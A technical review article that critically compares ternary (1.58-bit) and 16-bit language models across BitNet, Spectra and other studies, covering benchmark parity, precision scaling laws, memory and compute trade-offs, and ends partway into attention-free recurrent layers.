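| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity, ternary | Perplexity, 16-bit | Accuracy, ternary | Accuracy, 16-bit |
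|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 143 | 12.87 | 12.33 | 44.3% | 45.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 77 | 11.29 | 11.25 | 45.4% | 46.2% |
| 3 billion | 33 | 9.91 | 10.04 | 50.2% | 49.7% |

The ternary model's perplexity is 4.4% worse than the 16-bit model's at the smallest size and 1.3% better at the largest. Training tokens per parameter also fall by a factor of four over that range, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and relative training length. The binary experiment has the same problem, but more severely.

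The 3-billion-parameter result looks more like a tie than a win for the ternary model. The 16-bit model did better on four of the seven tasks. The ternary model's higher average comes mostly from ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where the 16-bit model scored 25.6% and 24.6%, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. Without those two tasks, the 16-bit model's average is 0.2 points higher. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is also weak evidence, because both models scored just under 62%, roughly the score for always answering yes.

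Wang and colleagues also report that a slight difference in training loss remains at 3 billion parameters, but not in validation loss. They suggest that ternary models may overfit less. This seems unlikely because RedPajama contains over a trillion tokens, so a run of 100 billion need not repeat any text, and a model can hardly overfit text it sees only once. A simpler explanation is that the ternary model predicts its training mixture slightly worse, and the two test sets don't show it.

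To test whether ternary models still match 16-bit ones after longer training, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter ternary model on 2 trillion tokens, or about 670 per parameter. They followed the data recipe of StableLM-3B, an open model from Stability AI. The ternary model scored higher than StableLM-3B on all five benchmarks, averaging 74.34% compared with 73.22%.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The team took StableLM's scores from its technical report instead of training a matching 16-bit model, so the architecture, tuning and test procedure may all differ. The "4E1T" in StableLM-3B's full name stands for four passes through a trillion tokens, so its scores at 2 trillion presumably come from the middle of a longer run. Models usually improve when the learning rate comes down at the end of training, which would favor BitNet if its schedule ended at 2 trillion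 tokens.

### Spectra, the main independent test

*Spectra* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues, 2024) compares ternary models (TriLMs) with 16-bit ones (FloatLMs) at nine sizes from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. TriLMs follow much the same recipe as BitNet b1.58, but their activations stay at 16 bits, so the comparison isolates the effect of ternary weights better than BitNet's does.

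The table gives average accuracy across six reasoning tasks, plus accuracy on SciQ (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

| Parameters | Six tasks, ternary | Six tasks, 16-bit | SciQ, ternary | SciQ, 16-bit | LAMBADA, ternary | LAMBADA, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 million | 46.4% | 48.5% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 28.0% | 42.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 51.6% | 54.9% | 73.3% | 82.2% | 46.2% | 51.2% |
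| 1.5 billion | 52.5% | 56.7% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 46.2% | 55.5% |
| 2.4 billion | 57.3% | 59.2% | 84.2% | 87.2% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| 3.9 billion | 60.7% | 61.4% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 61.6% | 61.1% |

At 3.9 billion parameters, the two models are about level on these tests. But the gap on the six tasks grows from 2.1 points at 390 million parameters to 4.2 at 1.5 billion, before falling to 0.7 at 3.9 billion. (Small models score close to chance on some of these tasks, which leaves less room for a gap.) The case for parity on the six tasks therefore depends on the last row, and each row compares only one pair of training runs.

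Validation loss gives a less favourable result. TriLM 3.9B only matches the loss of FloatLM 1.1B, a model with less than a third as many parameters. Kaushal and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each family:

$$L_{\text{ternary}} = \frac{185}{N^{0.26}} + 1.76, \qquad L_{\text{16-bit}} = \frac{159}{N^{0.26}} + 1.67$$

At 3.9 billion parameters, these formulas give losses of 2.35 and 2.18, which puts the ternary model's perplexity about 19% higher. As N grows, the fractions shrink towards zero and the gap in loss approaches the difference between the constants, 0.09, which is roughly half the gap at 3.9 billion. The team describes the losses as converging and the remaining difference as insignificant at scale, but by its own calculation a ternary model with 330 billion parameters would still have a loss about 6% higher. Nine fairly small models can't determine the constants precisely, so the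 true limit might be zero, but this fit is not evidence that it is.

The deficit depends on the text. TriLM 3.9B predicts the Penn Treebank and LAMBADA at least as well as FloatLM 3.9B, but it is consistently worse on C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb, which are collections of web pages. It is also worse on Wikipedia, scientific papers and synthetic textbooks, so noise in web text can't be the whole explanation. Kaushal and colleagues note that these collections may overlap with the training data, and they suspect that ternary models memorise less of it.

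That fits poorly with their other claim, that ternary models store about as much knowledge as 16-bit ones. The SciQ scores at 3.9 billion parameters support this claim, and they report that the larger TriLMs do best for their memory size on two other knowledge tests, TriviaQA and MMLU. But SciQ is multiple choice, so a model can recognise an answer without being able to recall it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured stored facts directly and found that small ternary models retained only about a quarter as much as 16-bit ones.

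Kaushal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the gap to close. They fitted bell curves to the weights of their 16-bit models and found that the curves were narrower in larger models. A narrower distribution has lower entropy, so they infer that fewer bits can describe it. But a ternary layer divides its weights by their average size before rounding them. If the weights of every model form a bell curve, this division makes the curves identical, so their original width doesn't affect the rounding.

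### Why the two studies disagree

BitNet b1.58 matched the perplexity of its 16-bit baseline at 3 billion parameters, while TriLM did much worse than its own at 3.9 billion. One would expect BitNet to have the larger gap, because its activations are coarser. Training length could explain some of the difference, since the largest TriLM was trained on about 75 tokens per parameter and BitNet on 33. The two studies also measured loss on different text.

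The 16-bit baselines may matter just as much. Kaushal and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter BitNet b1.58 on 100 billion tokens. Its benchmark average fell between those that Ma and colleagues reported for their 700-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter models, so BitNet's scores seem reproducible. TriLM 1.1B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored higher than all three BitNet models but lower than the 16-bit model of its own size. This suggests that Spectra's 16-bit models were harder to beat than Ma and colleagues' baselines, although the training data differed too.

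Both studies changed the training settings as well as the weight format. BitNet used a training schedule developed for the ternary models, and took the 16-bit learning rates from earlier work without publishing a sweep. In Spectra, the ternary models used batches of 1 million tokens and the 16-bit models 2 million, so the ternary models got twice as many updates from the same text. At 3.9 billion parameters, the ternary model's peak learning rate was also eight times higher. Some difference in learning rate is justified, because ternary training needs high rates and using the same rate for both formats would handicap one of them. A fair test would tune each format separately and report the best result for each.

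*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (Veldanda, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter, though with tiny models of about 60,000 parameters that read text one byte at a time. Veldanda trained Transformers with the same parameter budget but different depths and widths, using three random seeds for each. After 16 million bytes of text, the worst shape with 32-bit weights had a loss 22.6% higher than the best. Making a model ternary raised its loss by a similar amount, about 20% to 22%.

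After 130 million bytes, the ternary penalty was only 5.3% to 8.6% for the three model shapes he trained for longer. Those models kept 14% to 22% of their parameters at 32 bits, which probably understates the penalty. But he also used one learning rate for both formats, which probably put the ternary models at a disadvantage. When he tested switching to ternary weights late in training, raising the post-switch learning rate about thirtyfold reversed the conclusion about that method.

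### Smaller replications, including a poor one

Nielsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *BitNet b1.58 Reloaded*, compared ternary and 16-bit models with 6 to 48 million parameters. The ternary models needed hidden layers twice as wide, which in their design meant twice as many parameters, to match the perplexity of the 16-bit ones. They consider this acceptable because a ternary model of double the size still takes far less memory, and they expect the gap to shrink in larger models that have more redundant weights. Nielsen, Galke and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *When are 1.58 bits enough?*, later tested Transformers that analyse text or convert one text into another. They report that ternary training was on par with 16-bit and 32-bit training, and sometimes better.

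*TernaryLM* (Nargund and Shukla, 2026) reports a much worse result. It compares two 132-million-parameter models, one ternary and one 32-bit, with the same architecture, data and training settings. On unseen children's stories, the ternary model had a perplexity of 58.42 and the 32-bit model 28.25. The paper presents this as a benefit of ternary weights because the ternary model's perplexity was about the same on its training text, while the 32-bit model's was far lower there, at 8.1. Ternary weights did reduce overfitting, but the 32-bit model still predicted the unseen stories better, with less than half the perplexity.

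This shows that swapping in ternary weights without adjusting the training can make a model much worse, but it isn't strong evidence about large ternary models. The models trained on a small corpus for 15 passes (its size is reported as 60 million tokens in one place and 12.9 million in another), and using the same settings for both models probably put the ternary one at a disadvantage.

Small models generally do worse with ternary weights, which fits the BitNet claim that the penalty shrinks as models grow. But no controlled test covers the sizes people mostly use. The ternary comparisons stop at 3.9 billion parameters, and the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) lists training models of 7 and 13 billion as future work, to find out whether parity holds. The tests are mostly short multiple-choice questions in English, which are easy by current standards, and Wang and colleagues leave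 mathematical reasoning and code generation to later work.

### The same memory

For a developer with limited memory, a ternary model only has to outperform the other models that fit in the same memory. It can have more parameters than they do, so it doesn't need to match a 16-bit model with the same number of parameters. Spectra allows this comparison because Kaushal and colleagues also used GPTQ to round their trained 16-bit models to 3 and 4 bits.

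| Model | Size in billions of bits | Average on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, 1.5 billion parameters | 8.9 | 55.6% |
| Ternary, 3.9 billion | 10.8 | 60.7% |
| 3-bit, 2.4 billion | 11.0 | 54.7% |
| 4-bit, 2.4 billion | 13.2 | 58.5% |
| 16-bit, 830 million | 13.3 | 53.3% |
| 4-bit, 3.9 billion | 20.6 | 60.7% |
| 16-bit, 3.9 billion | 63.8 | 61.4% |

On these tasks, the ternary model scores 7.4 points more than a 16-bit model that takes up more memory, and it matches the score of a 4-bit model with the same parameter count while using about half the memory. The saving would be larger if the embeddings and output layer, which account for nearly half of the ternary model's memory, weren't kept at 16 bits. They take up a smaller share of memory in larger models.

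Ternary models may lose their advantage over 4-bit models when compared on loss. According to the fitted formula, FloatLM 1.5B has a loss of 2.32 and FloatLM 2.4B a loss of 2.24. In Wang and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter test, rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ added about 0.055 to the loss. If it adds as much here, the 4-bit versions would have losses of about 2.38 and 2.30. TriLM 3.9B, with a loss of 2.35, falls between them in both loss and memory. This estimate is rough because it applies a penalty measured in one experiment to models from another, but it puts ternary and 4-bit weights about level for the same memory.

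Spectra also has no 4-bit models made with quantization-aware training, which usually costs less accuracy than post-training rounding.

### The same training cost

Ternary weights don't change the number of training operations, so if we accept the benchmark results at 3.9 billion parameters, a ternary model needs almost six times less memory for the same training compute. The tradeoff is much worse if we judge by loss. TriLM 3.9B and FloatLM 1.1B reach the same loss on the same text, and the ternary model takes 1.7 times less memory but 3.5 times as many training operations.

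The same caution applies to BitNet's larger comparisons. Wang and colleagues point out that a 70-billion-parameter ternary model costs less to run than a 13-billion-parameter 16-bit one. However, training it on the same text would take more than five times as many operations as training the smaller model. A company serving the model to millions of people might recover the extra training cost, but a laboratory training it for a few experiments would not.

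Kaushal and colleagues argue that ternary weights could still make training cheaper. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient, because a small model costs less to run afterwards. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. A larger model could reach the same quality with fewer training operations, but it would need more memory for every user. If ternary weights removed the need for most of that extra memory, developers could train larger models on less text. Training would become cheaper only if this saving outweighed the effect of the extra parameters that ternary models need to reach a given loss. Spectra can't show whether it would, because all its models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

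## Does the gap grow with longer training and larger budgets?

Kaushal and colleagues measured how the gap to 16-bit models changes with size, but not how it changes with training length. To separate the two, researchers train a grid of models that varies both and fit a formula to the losses. Most start from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), known as the Chinchilla law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

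E is the loss that remains however large the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D become. A precision-aware law adds the number of bits per weight, and where that number enters the formula largely determines whether the gap grows. If rounding only makes N effectively smaller, longer training doesn't change the gap in loss, and the gap shrinks in larger models. If rounding adds an error that grows with D, the gap widens with longer training. If rounding adds a fixed error, the gap never closes, however large the model. Researchers have proposed laws of all three types.

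### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models at 3 to 16 bits. The main grid had 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, or up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter. They found that rounding the weights during training had about the same effect on loss as removing some of them:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_w}\right), \qquad \gamma_w = 2.67$$

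P is the number of bits per weight. According to the paper's appendix, the actual fit also had a constant of 0.30 in the exponent, which the main text omits for readability. The table gives the effective size of a 10-billion-parameter model with and without the constant.

| Bits per weight | Effective size, formula as printed | Effective size, with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 4.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
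| 4 | 7.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 8 | 9.5 billion | 9.3 billion |

(The appendix is unclear about the constant's sign. With a plus sign, the formula reproduces the paper's main result, and without the constant it doesn't.)

The first row is an extrapolation, because Kumar and colleagues tested no weights below 3 bits. Their rounding method also wouldn't work at 1.58 bits, because it sets the scale by the largest weight, which would round most weights to zero. BitNet uses the average instead. So the law doesn't show that a ternary model wastes more than half of its parameters.

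With the paper's constants, ternary weights would raise the loss of a 220-million-parameter model by 0.15 to 0.31, but that of a 10-billion-parameter model by only 0.02 to 0.05. The predicted gap doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, because precision appears only in the formula's parameter term.

The paper is better known for its conclusion that 7 to 8 bits is the best precision for training, whatever the budget. That conclusion doesn't directly apply to ternary models, because it assumes that the weights, activations and key-value cache all have the same precision and that training compute falls in proportion to the number of bits. BitNet keeps its activations at 8 bits, and ternary training saves no arithmetic. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, runs with 3-bit activations often diverged, while runs with 3-bit weights trained normally. They also warn that their constants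 depend on the architecture and data, and that design changes like BitNet's can close much of the gap.

### Rounding a well-trained model

By contrast, when Kumar and colleagues rounded finished 16-bit models in the same paper, the damage grew with the number of training tokens. In heavily trained models, it eventually outweighed the benefit of more data.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. It used more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens. GPTQ rounded them to 2, 3 or 4 bits. The fitted increase in loss is:

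$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.53}}{N^{0.23}\,P^{5.50}}$$

Doubling the training data multiplies the loss increase from rounding by 1.4, doubling the model size reduces it by about 15%, and halving the number of bits multiplies it by 45. The paper estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens before rounding to 4 bits raised its loss by 0.2. At 2 bits, 7 billion tokens would be enough. The suggested explanation for the effect of longer training is that weights change very little late in training, often only in the third or fourth decimal place, so rounding moves them far outside the range the model has recently used.

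The law in this paper describes 16-bit models rounded after training. BitNet models are not built that way, though critics often cite the paper against ternary models. One short experiment tested native ternary training by comparing BitNet b1.58 replicas with 16-bit models at 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The replicas matched or beat the 16-bit models at first, probably because they used a higher learning rate. The smaller replica then fell behind, and the larger one did too, but later.

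This suggests that native ternary models also lose ground as training continues, only later. But the evidence is a chart of training loss over the early and middle parts of the runs, with no fitted law. Wang and colleagues found that a ternary model's loss drops sharply when the learning rate comes down near the end of training, so some of the gap might have closed by the end of these runs.

### Native ternary models on more data

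Better evidence comes from the Spectra team's follow-up. Vaidhya, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Spectra 1.1*, trained ternary models at five sizes from 99 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on 20, 40, 75 and 150 billion tokens. In the conference version, *Scaling Laws and Efficient Inference for Ternary Language Models* (2025), they also fitted the law to 16-bit models. With N in millions and D in billions, the results are:

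$$L_{\text{ternary}} = 2.19 + \frac{4.73}{N^{0.32}} + \frac{5.18}{D^{0.81}}, \qquad L_{\text{16-bit}} = 2.17 + \frac{7.86}{N^{0.56}} + \frac{3.42}{D^{0.53}}$$

For models that have already trained for a while, Vaidhya and colleagues' formula doesn't support their conclusion that ternary models benefit more from extra data than from extra parameters. They base this conclusion on the exponent on D, which is much larger than the one on N. But a large exponent makes the data term fall quickly, so little of it is left to remove. For a ternary model with 1.1 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.10, while doubling the tokens would lower it by only 0.04. The same extra tokens would lower a 16-bit model's loss by 0.07.

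The gap between the two formulas therefore grows with training length. The table shows this gap at 1.1 billion parameters, together with the number of tokens a 16-bit model of the same size would need to match the ternary model.

| Training tokens, ternary model | Gap in loss | Tokens for a 16-bit model to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.13 | 15 billion |
| 40 billion | 0.14 | 24 billion |
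| 75 billion | 0.18 | 34 billion |
| 150 billion | 0.22 | 45 billion |

By this measure, the ternary model needs 1.4 times as much training data as the 16-bit model in the table's first row and 3.4 times as much in the last. If the formula holds beyond 150 billion tokens, a ternary model of this size cannot get below a loss of 2.69, which the 16-bit model reaches after about 67 billion tokens.

Increasing model size has the opposite effect. At 150 billion tokens, the gap falls from 0.36 for the smallest model to 0.22 for the largest. When parameters and tokens grow together, at roughly 100 to 140 tokens per parameter, the gap stays between 0.22 and 0.25. So BitNet's claim that larger models lose less and the claim that longer training makes ternary weights worse can both be true. Developers who increase both model size and training tokens might see little change in the gap.

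The fits call for caution because each has five constants and rests on about twenty training runs. The conference paper also lists the 16-bit models as ten times larger than the ternary ones. This is probably a misprint, and it wouldn't affect the growth of the gap with tokens, which comes only from the data terms. The team also dropped the two-stage learning-rate schedule that improved BitNet's final loss, which may have put the ternary models at a disadvantage.

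However, the formulas come close to one result from well outside the fitted range. At 3.9 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they predict a gap of 0.16, and the first Spectra study, which used different training data, found about 0.17.

At 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the ternary model's predicted perplexity is 13% worse than the 16-bit model's, but Ma and colleagues measured a tie for BitNet. BitNet's shorter training therefore explains only a small part of its disagreement with Spectra. Differences in the 16-bit baselines or test data probably explain more.

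Vaidhya and colleagues also trained three larger ternary models on 1.2 trillion tokens. The largest, with 3.7 billion parameters, was still improving when training ended, after about 330 tokens per parameter. It scored 36.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.2% for Meta's first Llama 7B. It matched Llama on easy science questions but scored only 54% at predicting the last word of a passage, compared with Llama's 74%. These results show that long ternary training still works, but not how large the gap is, because Llama has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on different text, and the team trained no matching 16-bit model.

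### The best use of a fixed amount of memory

In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta looked for the weight precision that gives the best accuracy in a given amount of memory. They converted eight models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters to 1, 1.58 (ternary), 2, 3 and 4 bits, choosing a rounding rule for each bit width separately. For a given size in memory, the ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models were about equally accurate and often beat the 4-bit ones, while the binary models were clearly worse. Liu and colleagues prefer 2 bits to ternary in practice because computers handle 2-bit values more easily.

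Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions partly because they used poor rounding rules at low precision. In their tests, learning the scale of ternary and 2-bit weights during training worked better than calculating it from the weights. Huang and colleagues had found the reverse after converting Llama models on 10 billion tokens. Ternary conversion in Liu and colleagues' tests kept improving until about 30 billion tokens, so the learned scales in Huang and colleagues' study may have needed more training.

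Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, recommend even lower precision. They trained models with 0.8, 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on 8 to 50 billion tokens, and rounded only the weights, starting after 1,000 ordinary training steps. One set of models used evenly spaced weight values, including ternary ones. The other used k-means, a clustering method that places the allowed values where the weights lie. Every block of 64 weights had its own 16-bit scale, which added a quarter of a bit per weight. They fitted Kumar and colleagues' formula without the extra constant, and obtained a γ of 3.71 for evenly spaced values and 3.32 for k-means. A smaller γ means that rounding reduces the effective parameter count less.

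The fits imply that a developer with fixed memory should use the fewest bits that train stably and spend the savings on parameters. But this follows from the formula whatever the data. If memory is M = N × P, the effective size is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = M\,\frac{1 - e^{-P/\gamma_w}}{P}$$

The fraction falls as P rises for every positive γ, so no set of training results could have made the formula favour a higher precision.

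The small constant that Kumar and colleagues included removes this guarantee. Five gigabytes can hold 10 billion 4-bit weights or about 25 billion ternary ones. Including the constant reduces the 4-bit model's effective size from 7.8 billion to 7.0 billion weights and the ternary model's from 11.3 billion to 6.3 billion, so the 4-bit model becomes the effectively larger one. The best precision with the constant is about 2.7 bits, just below the lowest that Kumar and colleagues tested.

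This calculation also explains much of the apparent disagreement between the papers. With the same constants, the best precision is 7 to 8 bits when everything is rounded and training costs depend on precision, but under 3 bits when only the weights are rounded and memory is fixed. *QuEST* (2025), which rounds both weights and activations during training, reports the best trade-off at around 4 bits, between those two results.

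Maskey and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing three larger models that use similar amounts of memory: a 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters, a 4-bit one with 12 billion and a 1-bit one with 31 billion. They report that the 1-bit model did best on tasks that require writing an answer, a more realistic test than most ternary studies use. But a 31-billion-parameter model needs almost eight times as many operations per training token as a 4-billion one, so the comparison is relevant to developers who have little memory for inference and plenty of compute for training.

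The two studies still disagree about 1-bit weights, which came last in ParetoQ and first in *1-Bit Wonder*. Both compare weight precisions at fixed memory, so a difference in what they round can't explain this. Their rounding methods and starting points do differ. In *1-Bit Wonder*, training with evenly spaced 1-bit weights often crashed early unless the average was subtracted first, while training with k-means weights was stable. ParetoQ started from fully trained 16-bit models, and *1-Bit Wonder* from almost untrained ones.

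Training length may matter too. According to Vaidhya and colleagues' formulas, a 1.1-billion-parameter ternary model has a loss of 3.15 after 20 billion tokens and 2.78 after 150 billion. A 4-bit model with the same weight memory would have about 430 million parameters. At 16 bits, a model of that size has losses of 3.13 and 2.67 after the same amounts of training. If 4-bit training adds about 0.03, as it did in an experiment described below, the 4-bit model's losses would be about 3.16 and 2.70, which is roughly equal to the ternary model's after the shorter run and clearly lower after the longer one. This compares only loss, and Spectra's ternary models did better on benchmark accuracy than their losses suggested.

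### Errors that more training does not remove

Laws that treat rounding as a loss of parameters imply that a large enough model can always compensate. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, published in October, argue that some of the error is permanent:

$$L = \left(A(\rho_N N)^{-\alpha} + B(\rho_D D)^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma} + \epsilon_f + \epsilon_b + E$$

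The factors ρ reduce the effective numbers of parameters and tokens. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, account for rounding in the forward and backward passes. Neither term depends on model size or training length.

Latent weights that keep crossing a rounding threshold are one source of permanent error. In a small example from the paper, a model has one weight, and the loss is the squared distance between the rounded weight and an ideal value of 0.25. The weight must round to an integer, so the best choice is 0, with a loss of 0.0625. But the latent weight cycles around 0.5 forever and rounds to 1 at one step in four, so the average loss is 0.1875, three times the best possible. A smaller learning rate makes the steps smaller but doesn't change the average.

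In a real run, the learning rate falls until most weights stop crossing their thresholds, so this example may exaggerate the problem. Still, Kim and colleagues' law predicted the losses of larger and longer runs better than earlier laws, with a mean squared error up to 11 times lower. Their own experiments covered 280 to 910 million parameters and 13 to 36 billion tokens.

Kim and colleagues also predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues predicted that it stays the same. Under Kim and colleagues' law, a developer with more compute can reduce the parts of the loss that depend on N and D, but the permanent error stays and becomes a larger share of the remaining loss. Eventually, reducing that error is worth the slower arithmetic of higher precision.

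Kim and colleagues' results are only indirectly relevant to ternary models, because they tested nothing below 4 bits and because low precision makes training faster in their setting, which ternary weights don't. In a 430-million-parameter model, using the 4-bit NVFP4 format in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.03, from 3.245 to 3.275. The ternary gap in Vaidhya and colleagues' fits is several times larger. The constants in those fits, 2.19 and 2.17, differ by about 0.02, which could be a permanent ternary error. The first Spectra study gave 0.09. Neither fit is precise enough to rule out a permanent error of zero.

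Other laws include an error that grows with data. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues' formula deviated significantly from the paper's low-precision results. It concludes that any model trained at low precision gets worse beyond some amount of data, and that this amount is greater for larger models and higher precision. Chen and colleagues (2025) also proposed a formula in which rounding error grows with the number of tokens. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, object that such a term must eventually dominate, so the predicted loss rises to infinity as training continues without end. This objection seems right in the limit, but a growing term could still describe the range in which people train models.

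### Dividing a run between 16-bit and ternary training

A developer can also train at 16 bits for most of a run and switch to ternary weights near the end. Liu and colleagues tested different ways of dividing 100 billion tokens between the two stages, using a 125-million-parameter model. Accuracy was highest when about 90% of the tokens went to 16-bit training and 10% to training with rounding. This was better than both ternary training from the start and rounding a finished model without further training.

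The low-precision phase did more than round the weights to the nearest allowed values. In models converted to 3 or 4 bits, the weights changed by 10% to 20%, and accuracy returned almost to its original level after about 10 billion tokens. At 2 bits or fewer, the weights changed by around 40%, and accuracy levelled off below the original after about 30 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues infer that a ternary model has to rebuild some of what it learned.

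Dremov and colleagues, at Apple, found that 10% is usually too little. They ran 757 experiments at 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits. The smallest model, with 86 million parameters, trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The best share for low-precision training depended on S, the number of training tokens per byte of rounded weights:

$$f = e^{-6.73/\ln S}$$

A 1.58-bit weight takes up about 0.2 bytes, so a ternary model trained on 33 tokens per parameter has an S of about 167 and should spend 27% of its tokens on ternary training. The share rises to 38% at the 214 tokens per parameter of Llama 3 70B, and to 48% at the roughly 1,900 of Llama 3 8B. These shares are interpolated, because Dremov and colleagues tested 1-bit and 2-bit weights but not ternary ones.

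A poor division of training between the 16-bit and low-precision phases can waste many tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 1-bit weights, the researchers calculate that the best division can sometimes match the loss of a fixed 10% low-precision share with only about half the training tokens. They also propose lowering the learning rate during the low-precision phase instead of before it, because lowering it earlier uses tokens on fine adjustments to the 16-bit weights that rounding then destroys.

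Dremov and colleagues say the earlier study didn't explore how the best share varies with training length and model size, but that can't fully explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' experiment used 800 tokens per parameter, for which the newer formula recommends about 45% ternary training instead of 10%. The formula's average error, about 9 percentage points, is far too small to account for this gap. The methods also differ, since Liu and colleagues measured accuracy instead of loss and ran a complete learning-rate cycle in each phase. The learning rate after the switch may matter too, as it did in Veldanda's test.

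A developer training a new model needs about the same total number of operations however the training is divided between 16-bit and ternary weights. The division matters more to a developer who already has a 16-bit model. For Llama 3 8B, 30 billion tokens of ternary training would be only 0.2% of the original training. Conversion on that scale could produce a usable ternary model with very little extra compute, although the model would probably be worse than one with more ternary training.

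### From these runs to frontier training

The table gives the largest model and the longest training in each fitted grid. For Dremov and colleagues, it gives the largest model's longest run, because their smallest model trained on more tokens than their largest. Some of the other grids may not include a run of the largest model at the longest training, so the estimate of 6 × N × D is an upper limit for them.

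| Study | Lowest weight precision | Largest model and longest training | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 bits | 220 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 3 × 10^19 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 bits | 910 million, 36 billion | 2 × 10^20 |
| Vaidhya and colleagues | ternary | 1.1 billion, 150 billion | 1 × 10^21 |
| Maskey and colleagues | 1 bit | 3.9 billion, 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |
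| Dremov and colleagues | 1 bit | 759 million, 669 billion | 3 × 10^21 |

Several teams checked their results on somewhat larger models, up to 1.7 billion parameters for Kumar and colleagues and 2.2 billion for Dremov and colleagues. Training Llama 3 70B, which was released in 2024 and is not the largest model in its family, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the last row of the table.

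The laws' predictions differ widely when extrapolated that far. For a ternary model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, Vaidhya and colleagues' formulas predict a gap in loss of 0.12, or about 13% higher perplexity, while Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts a gap of 0.01 to 0.02.

Even the smaller gap could represent a lot of training, because additional tokens lower the loss very little after the first trillions. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, a 16-bit model of the same size would need only 0.8 to 2 trillion tokens to reach the loss that the ternary model reaches after 15 trillion. By Vaidhya and colleagues' formulas, it would need about 0.4 trillion. These estimates are too uncertain for planning a training run, but they suggest that a ternary model can have nearly the same loss as its 16-bit counterpart and still miss most of the benefit of long training.

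## Can a language model do without matrix multiplication altogether?

The ternary Transformers discussed so far all keep attention, which multiplies activations by each other, so ternary weights don't help there.

For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The matrices that produce these vectors can be ternary. But the layer then multiplies each entry of the new token's query by the matching entry of every earlier token's key, and adds up the products to get one score per earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores into fractions that sum to one, which the layer uses to average the values.

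Every number in the KV cache is therefore multiplied once for each new token. For Llama 2 13B and a text of 8,192 tokens, attention needs about 3.4 billion multiplications per new token, compared with the 13 billion that ternary weights would remove. At around 32,000 tokens, attention would need as many multiplications as the linear layers did at 16 bits.

### Ternary queries and keys

Zhu and colleagues first tried to make attention ternary. If queries and keys contain only -1, 0 and +1, the layer can compute attention scores by adding and subtracting. They describe the resulting attention map as ternary too, which would remove the multiplications by the values. But a sum of ternary products can be any integer, so making the map ternary requires a rounding step that the paper doesn't explain. They trained a Transformer with 370 million parameters this way, and its loss failed to converge.

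They suggest that the cause may be outliers, which are activations that the model depends on and that are much larger than the rest. For example, a query of (0.3, -0.2, 6.0, 0.4) has an average absolute value of 1.725, so absmean rounding turns it into (0, 0, 1, 0). The three ordinary entries are lost, and the outlier becomes 1.725 instead of 6.0 when scaled back. Training can adjust each latent weight so that rounding does little harm, but queries and keys are different for every token.

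The evidence is a single training curve at one model size. It shows that this way of making attention ternary failed, but a better rounding method might still work.

### From a gated recurrent unit to a MatMul-free layer

Zhu and colleagues then replaced attention with a recurrent layer. A recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and keeps a vector of fixed size, the hidden state, which it updates at every token. Their starting point was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014:

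$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(x_t W_{xr} + h_{t-1} W_{hr} + b_r) \\
f_t &= \sigma(x_t W_{xf} + h_{t-1} W_{hf} + b_f) \\
c_t &= \tanh(x_t W_{xc} + (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) W_{cc} + b_c) \\
h_t &= f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot c_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here x is the current token's vector, h is the hidden state, and each b is a vector of trained constants. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the last line, the forget gate f sets the fraction of each old entry that stays, and the candidate c makes up the rest. If an entry of the hidden state is 2.0, its forget gate is 0.9 and the candidate is -1.0, the new entry is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (-1.0) = 1.7. The reset gate r scales the old state before it enters the candidate.

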